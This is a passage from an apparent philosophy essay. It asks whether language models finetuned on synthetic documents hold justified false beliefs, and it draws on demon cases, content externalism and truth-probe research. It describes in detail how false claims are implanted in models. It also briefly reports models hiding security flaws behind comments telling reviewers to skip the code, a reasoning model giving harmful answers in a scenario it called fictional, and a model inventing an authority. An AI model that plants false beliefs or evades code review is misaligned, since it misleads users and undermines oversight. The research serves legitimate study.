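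A model trained on Luke's sentence gets a word with the same history. Mandelkern and Linzen think this may be enough for the word to refer to Peano, but only if the model belongs to our speech community, and they leave open whether it does. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, don't think it needs to. They argue that a model's words can refer derivatively, through a causal chain back to the text it learned from. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) opposes this view.

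If either account is right, a false corpus written in ordinary words will usually produce false beliefs about our world. This should hold even when a machine wrote the documents, since the machine got its words from human text. The bridge models then escape the objection altogether. The same bridge stands in both worlds and both sets of authors were writing about it, so the models share a belief even by a content externalist's standards. (The cakes are less tidy. A world where they bake best at 450°F might need a different kind of sugar, and then "sugar" would refer to different things in the two worlds, as "water" does on Earth and Twin Earth.)

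Some fabrications are harder to classify. In another of Krestnikov's corpora, a program replaced every "Paris" with "Tokyo" and every "France" with "Japan" in Wikipedia articles. A model trained only on such text would put the Eiffel Tower in Tokyo. Luke's example suggests that this is a false belief about Tokyo, because a name doesn't change its reference just because the description fits something else. But whoever wrote Luke's sentence meant Peano, while everything the model learned under the name "Tokyo" came from people writing about Paris. It seems at least as reasonable to say that the model has a true belief about Paris, which it has learned to call "Tokyo".

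At the far extreme, someone could invent every person and place in the corpus, so that the names referred to nothing. Such a corpus would be more like a novel than a lie, and it isn't clear that a model trained on it would have false beliefs about anything. Or a program could write accurate reports of events in a detailed simulation, using words that had no other use. Chalmers doesn't discuss models trained on text, but by reasoning similar to his, a model trained on these reports might have mostly true beliefs about the simulated world.

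### Deception that starts late

Content externalism is little help to reliabilists if the deception begins after the victim has acquired ordinary thoughts. In a case from Juan Comesaña, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person lives normally for thirty years before a demon starts to make her hallucinate. She already knows what trees are, so when she believes there is a tree ahead, her belief is about real trees and is false. Yet she seems no less justified than she was the day before the hallucinations began.

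Chalmers accepts that late victims have false beliefs. Suppose someone connected you to a simulation yesterday, and you now seem to be in a Las Vegas casino while your body is in a laboratory in Tucson. Your idea of Las Vegas refers to the city in the world where you have spent most of your life, so your belief that you are there is false. Your belief that there is water in the oceans is still true. By contrast, a person created yesterday in a brand-new simulation, complete with memories, would be mostly right about the present and wrong about the past.

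Finetuning on synthetic documents deceives the cake model late, after pretraining on ordinary text has already given "cake" and "oven" whatever reference they have. The new documents use these words for the same things, so they teach the model something false about real cakes. Even if a developer continued until the fabricated text outweighed everything else, this would not obviously change what "oven" refers to, unless the new text used the word for something else. A model trained only on false text from the beginning is closer to the lifelong victim, but its words would still get their reference from the way the forgers used them.

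When the deception comes late, the new material also has to fit with the old. Feldman and Conee describe Hilary, a brain recently moved to a vat, who believes he had oatmeal for breakfast yesterday because his captors induced the memory. If the memory is vivid and oatmeal is a typical breakfast for him, they consider his belief well justified, although it is false. If the memory is faint, and he finds oatmeal distasteful and can't think why he would have eaten it, the belief is not well justified. The cake model's 450°F may resemble the second memory more than the first, depending on how much the old recipes still influence the model.

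### What the duplicates still share

The case of someone deceived only late in life is enough to challenge reliabilism, but internalists also want to say that a lifelong victim is as justified as we are. If her thoughts are about different things from ours, and that difference counts as mental, then she isn't our mental duplicate, and mentalism doesn't imply that she is equally justified.

Access internalists have a related worry, which Carter and Palermos trace to BonJour in *Epistemic Internalism, Content Externalism and the Subjective/Objective Justification Distinction*. If your surroundings help determine what you believe, you may not be able to tell by reflection what the full content of your beliefs is. You may then also be unable to tell by reflection how well one belief supports another, which bears on whether you are justified.

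Internalists usually respond by comparing only states that don't depend on surroundings. Carter and Palermos describe Stan, the victim of an elaborate deception, who thinks there is water in front of him because he seems to see a lake and believes that lakes contain water. His undeceived counterpart reasons in the same way. Even if their surroundings make their beliefs differ in *wide* content, the two share a *narrow* content, which is what remains when we leave out what the surroundings contribute. James Chase argued that the relations between these narrow contents justify Stan's belief, and the same relations hold for his counterpart. *On the compatibility of epistemic internalism and content externalism* suggests, more simply, that internalists need only the fact that the two worlds are indistinguishable to the people in them.

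Howell (2014), in *Epistemic internalism and perceptual content*, argues that this response commits internalists to the view that how an experience feels is enough to determine how it presents the world. "Things seem the same" can mean that two experiences feel the same, or that they present the world as being the same way. The demon guarantees only that they feel the same, but an experience supports a belief about a tree by presenting a tree.

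Howell thinks internalism leads to trouble with colours. Suppose Jack has the same sensation when he sees red things that Jill has when she sees green ones. If sensation alone settles which colour an experience represents, Jack and Jill represent the same tomato as having different colours. The tomato can't have both colours in the same place, and there is no good reason to side with either of them, so Howell concludes that neither sees its colour correctly. The same would be true of everyone else. Internalists can resist this argument at several points, but only by taking on further commitments about perception.

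We can't assume that a model feels anything. Duplicate models share their weights and their activations, the numbers a model computes as it works through its input, but a list of numbers isn't by itself about ovens. The most promising candidate for a model's narrow content is its pattern of inference. Whatever state produces the cake model's answer "450°F" also leads it to conclusions about things like equipment budgets, and would lead a duplicate to the same conclusions in any world. Mandelkern and Linzen similarly say that language models work with connections between words rather than connections to the world.

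An internalist could therefore leave open what a model's words refer to and still ask whether it draws sensible conclusions. That would matter most for a model trained only on invented text. The cake model's words, if they refer at all, already refer to real cakes and ovens, so the remaining question is whether finetuning made the model believe the claim or only repeat it.

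## Whether models believe the falsehoods they are trained on

Someone who believes a claim does more than repeat it. A baker who believes that cakes need 450°F will set the oven to 450°F, advise friends to do the same, and be surprised when the cakes burn. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to models in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*. They count a model as believing a claim if it behaves "consistently with that fact in a wide range of contexts", though they note some uncertainty about whether models have beliefs in a meaningful sense.

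This definition leaves out Hofweber and colleagues' requirement that a belief be the kind of state that is supposed to be true. But it lets us compare an *implanted claim*, which a model learns from synthetic documents, with ordinary knowledge from pretraining. Models learn in pretraining that Paris is the capital of France, and they draw on this when it matters. If that is a belief, then an implanted claim that works in the same way is presumably a belief too. Slocum and colleagues turned this comparison into a set of tests. They use *belief depth* to mean how closely an implanted claim behaves like ordinary knowledge from pretraining.

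### How researchers implant a claim

Wang and colleagues' method starts with a "universe context", a several-paragraph description of a world where the claim is true. A language model condenses this into a list of key facts. For each fact, the model lists types of document that might mention it, such as news articles or textbooks, then generates specific ideas for each type and writes several documents for each idea. Finally, the model criticizes and rewrites every document to make it more realistic and more consistent with the universe context.

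At first the rewriting seemed to make an enormous difference, but in June 2025 Wang and colleagues added a correction. A bug had kept the universe context from reaching the model that wrote the first drafts, so some drafts were inconsistent with it. After they fixed the bug, rewriting helped only modestly. They concluded that consistency matters a great deal and that realism seems to matter much less.

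Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, some 20 million tokens in total, to implant one claim. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web documents and put a short tag at the start of each synthetic one. Without these precautions, the finetuned model tends to bring up the claim where it doesn't belong. For example, a model that has learned a false story about the drug Relyvrio might mention the drug in advice on choosing a career in healthcare policy. The tag is a cue for when to write about the claim, so the model can learn the content without constantly bringing it up.

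Most of the experiments used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a model with 70 billion weights. Training usually began to instill the claims at between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and adding more documents helped most with the least plausible claims.

### Four classes of claim

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its pretraining text ends. Slocum and colleagues sorted 24 false claims into four classes, partly by this date and partly by how badly each claim conflicts with what the model has already learned.

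| Class | Example | Conflict with earlier training |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | None, because the earlier text stops before the event |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Contradicts reports of the event but not basic knowledge |
| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Sounds plausible but conflicts with technical knowledge |
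| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Conflicts with basic science or history |

Wang and colleagues sorted the false claims into three classes and put the cake claim among the egregious ones, so the cake model is a harder case than most. Their universe context also recommended frozen butter.

More plausible claims were generally easier to implant. Before any finetuning, Slocum and colleagues gave the original model multiple-choice questions and measured the probability it gave to the false answer. On most tests, this probability accounted for roughly 60% of the variation across the 24 claims in how well the implanting worked (r² near 0.6). The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 were less predictive.

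### Relying on a claim without being asked about it

The cake model's bakery budget came from one of three tests of *generality*, the extent to which a model uses an implanted claim outside direct questions about it. The budget was a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation of a quantity that depends on the claim through several steps. Hotter ovens wear out sooner, so a model that believes cakes should be baked at 450°F should estimate higher maintenance costs. In the other two tests, the model answered questions about causal implications, such as what safety rules a commercial bakery needs, and did practical tasks, such as writing the code for a smart oven. A second language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and Slocum and colleagues left out ambiguous answers.

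The researchers compared synthetic documents with two other methods, prompting and AlphaEdit. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 instructions designed to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the best. AlphaEdit directly alters selected weights to change what a subject is linked to, for example linking the best temperature for cakes to 450°F instead of 350°F. Because AlphaEdit works on short statements, they first had to break each universe context into single sentences.

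Direct editing mostly failed, often teaching a model one consequence of a claim but not a coherent set of beliefs. Prompting and synthetic documents both worked well for all but the egregious claims, and the models applied some claims to distantly related questions. For example, one that had learned the inverse cube law changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find exoplanets.

Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but changed how many different prompts they used to generate them. At one extreme, all 40,000 were paraphrases of the universe context. The variety of the documents made little difference when they asked the model about the claim directly, but models trained on more varied documents were much better at applying the claim elsewhere. So a model can learn to state a claim without learning to rely on it, which means that stating it correctly is weak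 evidence of belief.

Prompting did well on the generality tests, but following a prompt is different from believing it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, measured this difference by putting a false claim in a tag in the prompt. They counted a response as showing belief only if the model acted on the claim and never cited the tag or the prompt as its source. On simple questions, an ordinary 8-billion-weight model scored 0.09. When it went along with a claim, it almost always attributed the claim to the prompt, as someone might report a newspaper's claim without endorsing it.

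Sutradhar and Roger then trained the model on synthetic documents about many different false claims, putting each document's claim in the tag before it. On claims absent from its training, the score rose to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000. The model came close to models finetuned on the test claims themselves on causal implications and Fermi estimates, but it was worse at maintaining a claim under pressure. It also did worse on events after its cutoff, where it had no knowledge of its own and tended to attribute the claim to the prompt, which a model with the claim in its weights can't do because its prompt doesn't contain the claim.

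### Believing and pretending

An actor playing a baker with strange ideas about ovens can do everything on these lists without believing those ideas. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* raises this worry about the four tests that Wang and colleagues originally used. Two are multiple-choice, one uses open questions, and in the last the model reads descriptions of the true and the false world and decides which is more likely to be real.

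In the post, a Llama model finetuned on 10,000 documents with a false claim about honey going bad scored between roughly 50% and 80% on the four tests. The original model scored 100% on all four when instructed to pretend that the claim was true. Nobody would say that the original model believed the claim, so a high score on these tests can't establish belief.

Slocum and colleagues also told a model to pretend that a false claim was true. It did well on direct questions but gave up the claim when told to scrutinize its own reasoning, while finetuned models mostly did not. In the honey experiment, however, the pretending model kept almost perfect scores under similar pressure, so these tests don't settle whether finetuned models believe the falsehoods. The exact wording of the instruction to pretend may explain why the results differ.

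A different experiment gives better evidence that finetuned models aren't just pretending. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations that supported a false claim. Each conversation included an instruction saying that the claim was false and that the model must pretend it was true. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer acted as if the claim were true, so its pretence depended on being told to pretend. Models trained on ordinary synthetic documents use the claim without any such instruction, so they probably haven't learned to pretend in the same way.

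Another test is whether a model acts on a claim when doing so conflicts with something else it is trained to care about, such as keeping users safe. The honey post tries this with the claim that bleach works as a sports drink. But the post also describes a reasoning model, R1, that gave harmful answers in a scenario it had called fictional in its written reasoning. If models will cause harm to play a role, then acting on a harmful claim doesn't prove that a model believes it either.

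Some models fall between believing and pretending. Wang and colleagues taught Claude 3.5 Haiku the inverse cube law, and it used the law to solve physics problems. But when it had to choose between descriptions of that law and the inverse square law, it identified the inverse cube law as false. Another model was taught that human reviewers always skip code marked with a comment saying to ignore it. When instructed to hide security flaws in its code, it sometimes added such comments, although it almost never judged the claim true when it considered it.

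People also act on falsehoods they don't believe. Someone might keep a watch ten minutes fast and hurry because of it, but give the right time when asked. We wouldn't say that this person believes the watch, or ask whether the belief is justified. The gravity model is a less clear case, because it wasn't responsible for its own false training, but it is a poor match for the demon's victim, because Vicki still believes the tree is real when she thinks about it.

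According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), researchers have to use essentially the same methods to test whether a model believes an implanted claim as to test whether it believes anything else. Role-play and sensitivity to context complicate both tests. The paper also suggests that whether a belief holds steady across contexts depends mostly on its content, and less on how the model acquired it. This fits the experiments, in which plausible claims held up but the inverse cube law did not.

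### Truth probes

Researchers can also look for belief in a model's activations. A *truth probe* is a simple classifier that learns to tell statements the model represents as true from those it represents as false. If *a* is the list of activations at one layer when the model reads a statement, the probe computes

*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

where *w* is a list of weights, one for each activation, *b* is a constant, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The probe classifies the statement as true if *p* is above one half. Geometrically, *w* is a direction in the space of activations, and what matters is how far along it the statement lies.

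Wang and colleagues found *w* by subtracting the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones. They used 200 pairs of correct and incorrect translations between English and Spanish. The probe was also about 95% accurate on unrelated statements about cities and about which of two numbers is larger, so it had detected something more general than whether a translation is correct.

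Slocum and colleagues trained a similar probe on 200 general-knowledge questions and applied it to implanted claims. They counted a success only if the probe classified both the false claim as true and the original truth as false. Training on synthetic documents did well on this test for all but the most egregious claims, but so did prompting. Because a model can pass just by having the claim in its prompt, passing the standard probe is weak evidence of belief.

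*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why such a direction might exist. In ordinary text, true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside other falsehoods, so a model can predict what comes next more accurately if it keeps track of which kind of text it is reading. In the paper, a very small model trained on data with this pattern first memorized individual facts and only later learned to separate true statements from false ones.

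If larger models learn the distinction in the same way, a truth probe may partly detect the kind of text a statement tends to appear in. A false claim that appears in thousands of sober, consistent documents could then look true to the probe. This would also explain why a confident prompt can fool it. Hofweber and colleagues' doubts would remain, since a model could represent truth in this way just because doing so helps it predict text.

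The second test is harder to pass. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a single model with 8 billion weights, and added 20 topics on which they had implanted nothing. For each of the 60 topics, they trained a probe on the other 59 and tested it on that one. The probe is *adversarial* because its training data includes implanted falsehoods labelled as false. Training it is a search for any single direction that separates these falsehoods from truths, whether the model learned those truths in pretraining or from synthetic documents.

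The probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed every false event dated after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five dated before it. By this measure, the model represented the missed claims the same way it represented things it actually knew.

### Distinguishable is not disbelieved

Slocum and colleagues warn against concluding that the model secretly disbelieved the claims that the adversarial probe detected, because the probe may be responding to some other difference between the claims. You can probably tell which of your beliefs about history came from school and which came from films, but this doesn't mean that you disbelieve either group.

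They had tried to rule out the most obvious such difference by including implanted truths. A probe that only detected material from synthetic documents would have classified those truths as false too. When they repeated the test without the implanted truths, the probe flagged more of the events dated before the cutoff as false, which suggests that traces of the training method can help it.

The researchers also examined the adversarial probe with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into more interpretable features. Some of the features the probe relied on related to how normal or unusual a statement is. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web text did, so the probe may have learned to recognize claims presented as surprising, and people often believe such claims.

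Other features concerned hypothetical scenarios, and these are more troubling. If a model represents 450°F the way it represents something it was asked to suppose, then perhaps it is only supposing. The evidence for this is indirect, but unlike a mark of surprise, it bears on belief.

Questioning the model directly can be misleading for similar reasons. Slocum and colleagues told finetuned models that they had recently learned something false and asked what it was. Some named the implanted claim, but the models named it about as often when told that the recent information was *true*. They named the claim because it was salient, so their answers don't show that they considered it false.

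The cake model and its undeceived double have the same activations, so any probe that flags the 450°F claim as false in one will also flag it in the other. The probe would be wrong about the double, because the claim is true in the double's world. A probe therefore can't show that one model is less justified than the other. At most, it can show that both have doubts about the claim or that neither has a belief about it.

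A more direct approach is to look for signs of disbelief. Sutradhar and Roger used a "Jacobian lens", which translates a model's intermediate activations into the words they make it more likely to produce. They counted how often words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared while the model processed an answer that relied on a false claim. The count rose well above its usual level for the original model with the claim in its prompt. It also rose for a finetuned model when the answer relied on a claim the model hadn't been trained on, but stayed low for the claim it had been trained on.

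This is better evidence of belief than passing a standard truth probe, because the same test detects when a model is merely going along with its prompt. It isn't conclusive, since a model might represent something as false in a way that never appears as one of these words. But it is evidence against the idea that finetuned models silently reject what they say.

### Whether related beliefs change too

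The beliefs of the demon's victim all support each other. A claim implanted in a model starts out among beliefs that the model formed without it, so it matters whether those beliefs adjust to fit the claim. The exoplanet estimate suggests that they sometimes do.

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* found smaller changes. Its experiments used synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and the overdiagnosis of illness. The finetuned models expressed different sentiments when asked directly about these subjects, but their answers to loosely related questions and their behaviour in practical tasks stayed the same. Training on conversations that stated liberal or conservative beliefs had a wider effect, changing the models' behaviour on a task that measured gender bias. The ideological shift was still weaker on questions further from the original topics.

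These results may be compatible. A bakery's maintenance costs depend on how hot its ovens run, so a model that believes in baking at 450°F should change its estimate of those costs. A negative view of the gig economy has fewer definite consequences, and a model could hold it without having a reason to do other tasks differently. Researchers also chose the tasks in the generality tests because the implanted claim would affect the answer.

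Finetuning on a falsehood can also change beliefs that the falsehood gives no reason to change. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional, and compared the average probability they gave to "real" for 24 real things and 24 fictional ones, some of them invented for the test, like the "Ondari River". Models finetuned on a single false claim lost much of their ability to tell the two groups apart, although their scores on general knowledge and mathematics benchmarks hardly changed. The claim that cakes bake at 450°F, for example, is no reason to believe that the Ondari River exists. If finetuning on that claim also makes a model more likely to call the river real, some of its effect comes from disturbing the model in general rather than from inference. A change in a related belief is therefore evidence that the model has integrated the implanted claim only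 if the claim supports that change.

### The closest match to the demon's victim

Of the four classes, plausible events after the cutoff come closest to the demon case. One example is the claim that Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025. The model's earlier training text ended before then, so nothing in it contradicts the claim. After finetuning, models use such claims in their reasoning, and the adversarial probe can't distinguish them from the models' knowledge. Vicki is in a similar position, since nothing available to her counts against her belief that there is a tree.

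The cake model is in a weaker position because it retained information from old recipes that contradicted the claim it was finetuned on. In one example from Slocum and colleagues, this reasoning model brought up 350°F unprompted, acknowledged that this was common advice, and still settled on 450°F. It did seem to believe the claim, but whether it should have done so despite the contrary information is a further question.

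A late date doesn't by itself make a false claim plausible. One false claim used by Sutradhar and Roger is that in March 2026 CERN announced a new fundamental "chrono force" that acts only on particles moving faster than 0.9 times the speed of light. No earlier news report contradicts this, but what the model has read about physics makes it unlikely.

The plausible cases have their own weakness, because the models were already inclined to accept many of them. Slocum and colleagues chose real events that had surprised people, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and the false claim was often that the event hadn't happened. These events came after the original model's training cutoff, so it tended to favour the false version too, and it refused to answer about half of the open questions about them. The finetuned models still refused about a fifth, and the reported scores cover only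 the questions that the models answered. For some of these claims, finetuning may have done little more than turn a reasonable guess into a firm belief.

The adversarial probe's failure needs careful interpretation for the same reason. A model that has never received any information about an event has nothing in its weights that could mark a false report of it as false, so we should expect a probe to find nothing. The evidence that the model *believes* the report has to come mainly from how the model uses it. The probe's failure adds that, once the model does believe the report, nothing inside it indicates an error.

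## What evidence a model has once its documents are gone

Both bridge models answer 1931 when asked when the bridge opened, although their prompts contain nothing else about the bridge. They learned the date from documents that may no longer exist. If the models believe the answer, internalists have to find something inside the models that supports the belief, or accept that nothing does.

### Same weights, same verdict

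Feldman and Conee first state a broader thesis, that the justification of a person's beliefs *supervenes* on the person's mental states. There can be no difference in justification without a mental difference, even between people in different possible worlds. Mentalism's principle about mental duplicates follows from this thesis.

Feldman and Conee had people in mind, so to apply their thesis to models we have to assume that models have mental states and that a model's weights and input together determine those states. On these assumptions, the bridge models are mentally alike when given the same prompt, and equally justified in believing the 1931 date. If someone tells only one of them that the bridge's records are forgeries, they are no longer mental duplicates and may differ in justification.

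This verdict is only comparative. Two believers could be exactly alike and both have no evidence, so we still need to know what evidence the models have. Having evidence is also not quite enough to justify a belief. According to *Defending Internalism* (2025), a set of lecture notes on epistemology, evidentialists should also require that the person base the belief on evidence that supports it, and that the person's other evidence not cancel that support. A juror who has heard conclusive evidence of guilt but votes to convict because of the defendant's haircut doesn't have a justified belief.

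### What a model can report

Access internalists will also treat the bridge models alike, because each model can bring up whatever the other can when questioned. They disagree with mentalists about how much evidence a single model has. If some state in the weights sustains the answer 1931 but no question would get the model to describe that state, a mentalist can count it as evidence and an access internalist can't.

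Models are often poor at reporting where a belief came from. When Slocum and colleagues used their full training method, the finetuned models almost completely lost the ability to name the claim they had recently learned. In a related test, models did better when a second model questioned them over four turns, even though the questioner didn't know the answer. An access internalist would have to decide whether reflection with that much help still counts as the model's own.

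The reasons a model gives for a belief may not be the reasons it holds that belief. People also invent reasons after the fact, but they don't usually make up sources to support them. Sutradhar and Roger describe a model that received a false claim in its prompt, made up an authority to support it, and dismissed the true account as outdated. A finetuned model's explanations may be no more reliable than that model's.

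Requiring a model to know which of its states support which beliefs would be too strict. William Alston argued that the usual case for access internalism leads to a requirement of this kind, which few people could meet. Feldman and Conee agree that hardly anyone could meet it, and they reject it. On their view, someone with the right evidence can have a justified belief without any opinion about what justifies it. So if mentalism is true, a model's failure to state its reasons for a belief doesn't make the belief unjustified.

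### Sally's broccoli

People forget their sources too, and Goldman used this against internalism in *Internalism Exposed* (1999). In an example that Feldman and Conee quote, Sally read in the science section of the *New York Times* last year that broccoli is good for you. She still believes it, but no longer remembers where she learned it and has come across no other evidence for or against it. Goldman thinks her belief is still justified. If she can never recover her original evidence, internalists who look only at her present state of mind need to explain what justifies her belief.

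A language model is in Sally's position about nearly everything. Feldman and Conee offer two explanations of why her belief is justified, and we could try to extend both to models. The first is that her recollection is vivid and she feels confident about it. The second is that she has other evidence, such as the general reputation of vegetables and her knowledge that her memory is usually accurate about such things. They doubt that her belief would be justified if she had no background evidence and no reason to trust her memory.

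Goldman replied with a version of the case in which Sally read about broccoli in the *National Inquirer*, which he takes to be unreliable, and then forgot where she had read it. Her present state of mind is the same as in the original case, but Goldman says that her belief is unjustified. Feldman and Conee answer that her belief is reasonable, but that she lacks knowledge because it is only accidentally true, as in Gettier's cases.

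They support this by supposing that she also believes that peas are healthy, a belief she got from the *Times*. She has forgotten both sources but knows that she nearly always gets such beliefs from trustworthy places. It would be completely unreasonable for her to give up the belief about broccoli and keep the one about peas.

Strangely, this means Sally's belief became better justified when she forgot its source. While she remembered the tabloid, she had a *defeater*, information that removes a belief's justification by contradicting the belief or casting doubt on its source. According to Feldman and Conee, she lost the defeater when she forgot the source, and her general trust in her memory could then support the belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* lists forgotten defeat as a separate problem from forgotten evidence.

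Slocum and colleagues ran an experiment that resembles the tabloid case. They put a notice at the top of every training document stating that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. Another version of the notice also pointed out which statements were false. When asked, models easily recognized that such documents were untrustworthy. Yet training on them implanted the more plausible claims about as well as training on unmarked documents did. The notices weakened belief only in the egregious claims.

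After training, the model no longer has the documents or their warnings. By Feldman and Conee's reasoning, the resulting belief could be justified if the model retains no trace of the warnings and has enough other support for the claim. That seems generous, given that every document carried a warning. But we don't know whether a trace remains. If the weights still connect the claim with the warnings, a mentalist can say that the model still has the defeater, even if it never mentions it.

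### What is left to support the belief

Feldman and Conee's first explanation is hard to apply to models. The closest thing a model has to Sally's confidence is the probability it assigns to an answer, and training works by raising that probability. Every successfully implanted claim will therefore have a high probability, however it was implanted.

Alvin Plantinga raised a similar objection about people. If the felt attractiveness of a belief is evidence for it, he argued, then everyone has some evidence for whatever they believe. Feldman and Conee reply that many beliefs don't feel attractive. We accept some conclusions reluctantly because the reasons for them are good, and we believe other things out of fear. They add that a little evidence is not always enough to justify a belief. The first reply is harder to make for a model, because we have no clear way to separate a claim's seeming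 true to the model from the model's tendency to assert it.

A model may also have less reason than Sally to trust its memory, because its training text presumably included a good deal about language models producing confident falsehoods.

Their second explanation, background evidence, is more promising because synthetic documents usually teach a whole story. For example, Slocum and colleagues implanted the false claim that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. The description behind the documents credited the discovery to 2018 research by a Dr Elena Marconi and cited an Oxford institute's analysis of 14 million trades. All of this was invented. When someone asked the finetuned model to improve a trading program, its answer cited both Marconi and the institute, so the model had retained its invented sources, unlike Sally, who forgot her real one.

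If falsehoods can be evidence, as Egeland holds, the model has quite a lot of evidence for the claim. It believes that a researcher discovered the pattern and that a large study confirmed it, and these beliefs would support the claim if a person held them. For a mentalist, it doesn't matter that the same fabricator supplied both the claim and the research, unless the model has some indication of this.

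The cake model's background is less helpful, because the old recipes count against 450°F whatever its synthetic documents taught it about hot ovens.

Some implanted beliefs may have no support at all. Suppose an engineer edits a model's weights so that it answers 450°F instead of 350°F, without giving it any studies, authors or explanations. Nothing in the model supports 450°F apart from its tendency to give that answer. Feldman and Conee's doubts about a version of Sally who has no background evidence would apply to this model, even if it gave the answer with complete confidence.

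### Another demon, this time for internalists

So far we have counted everything stored in the weights as evidence the model might have. Some internalists would count less, and others would count more. In *Three Forms of Internalism and the New Evil Demon Problem* (2012), Andrew Moon argued that nearly all internalists face a version of the new evil demon problem themselves. Moon calls internalists *strong* if they think only present conscious states matter to justification, *moderate* if they think some unconscious ones matter too, and *historical* if they think some past states matter.

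The argument against moderate internalism compares three people. Fred, who has been working outside all day, looks at the horizon and thinks, "That's a beautiful sunset." He also believes that it is evening, though he isn't thinking about it. A woman who has just woken up sees exactly the same view and has the same thought, but she has no idea how long she slept. Fred's belief that he is seeing a sunset seems justified, but hers doesn't. Moderate internalists will explain the difference by Fred's background belief that it is evening.

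Melissa is just like Fred until a demon deletes her background belief. The demon itself sustains her belief about the sunset for three seconds, then puts everything back. Her experience continues without interruption. Moon maintains in *The New Evil Demon, a Frankfurt-style Counterfactual Intervener, and a Subject’s Perspective* that her belief about the sunset is justified the whole time. If so, the background belief wasn't what justified it.

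Kevin McCain, whom Moon is answering, thinks Melissa has lost an essential part of her evidence. On his view, during those three seconds she is in the same position as the woman who has just woken up, and she should suspend judgment. Moon replies that a historical internalist could treat her differently, because Melissa did believe earlier that it was evening. Her case would then be like Sally's, with a demon causing the forgetting. A strong internalist could say instead that all three beliefs are justified. Neither alternative satisfies Moon, who thinks the strong view wrongly counts the belief of the woman who has just woken up as justified, and that historical internalism has its own demon problem.

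Moon originally also described a twin of Augustine who shares his conscious life but has no unconscious states. McCain objected that this twin is impossible, because conscious beliefs require some unconscious states, such as those involved in having concepts. In Moon's revised case, the demon deletes only the unconscious states that the twin's conscious states don't require, but these include most of what moderate internalists would call his background reasons and defeaters. Moon still finds the twin's conscious beliefs as justified as Augustine's.

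McCain also holds that an unconscious state is evidence only if the person could bring it to mind by reflecting. To challenge this, Moon imagines a demon who leaves Melissa's background belief alone but is ready to distract her if she ever tries to recall it. She never tries, so the demon does nothing, and Moon thinks it would be odd if the demon's readiness alone made her belief unjustified. Moon doubts that McCain will share these intuitions and describes the result as a standstill.

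An engineer could in principle do to a model what the demon does to Melissa. Suppose that while the trading model is writing an answer, the engineer alters its weights so that it could no longer recall Marconi's research if asked, but every activation involved in the answer stays the same. The engineer then restores the weights. On a moderate view, the model's belief may have briefly lost some of its support, although its output and current processing did not change.

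That is hard to accept, but a strong view has a worse consequence for models. If we take a model's current activations as the counterpart of conscious states, the old recipes count against the cake model's belief only when they affect what it is computing. A model could avoid contrary evidence by not retrieving it. This favours counting what is stored in the weights as evidence, though someone who shares Moon's intuition about Melissa may disagree.

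Historical internalists count past states as evidence, along with present ones. Barnett (2022), in *Internalism, Stored Beliefs, and Forgotten Evidence*, argues that common reasons for being an internalist are compatible with this. Historical internalists would still treat the bridge models alike, because their training runs matched at every step. But suppose a random number generator happened to produce the same weights with no training. Someone who counts only present states would have to treat this model like the other two, while a historical internalist can say that it is worse off because it never had any evidence.

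### Do models weigh their sources?

The historical view helps a trained model only if its documents were once its evidence. During training, the model does briefly process each document, but an algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the text more probable. Training would look more like learning from evidence if good sources had a greater effect than bad ones.

There is some evidence that they can. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases. They then finetuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions about these people and on "definitions" linking each alias to a person. Each definition began with one of two random strings. Definitions that began with the first string matched the answers to the questions and the others didn't, so the strings worked like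 the names of a reliable and an unreliable source.

The researchers next trained the model on definitions of new aliases, this time without any questions. When tested, the model made more use of the definitions that carried the reliable string. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it was greater in larger models. But when asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model did better with definitions marked by a completely new string than with those marked by the reliable one, and the researchers weren't sure why.

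Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, studied models trained on conflicting information. The models learned faster from formal text and from text with fewer spelling errors, and favoured the claims in such text when sources disagreed. The researchers traced this to models' tendency to favour text with a given feature when such text usually agrees with most of the data. Changing how often it agrees can create a new preference or remove an old one.

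Slocum and colleagues tested credibility more directly and found much less effect. They rewrote one set of synthetic documents in several ways, including a version where every person and institution was real and well known, one where they were all fictional but believable, and one with no recognizable sources. The models learned the false claims equally well from all three. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so it isn't clear which change was responsible.

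It did matter whether the documents stated the intended story directly and whether they agreed with it. Wang and colleagues had also found that agreement mattered. Making a poor set of documents more direct or more consistent with the story helped substantially, while making it more realistic helped much less.

These findings may be compatible. If models favour reliable-looking text because it tends to agree with other text, then how reliable a source looks should matter most when sources disagree. The synthetic documents all agreed with each other. They did conflict with what the models had learned in pretraining, but famous institutions apparently didn't help overcome that conflict, although one might have expected them to.

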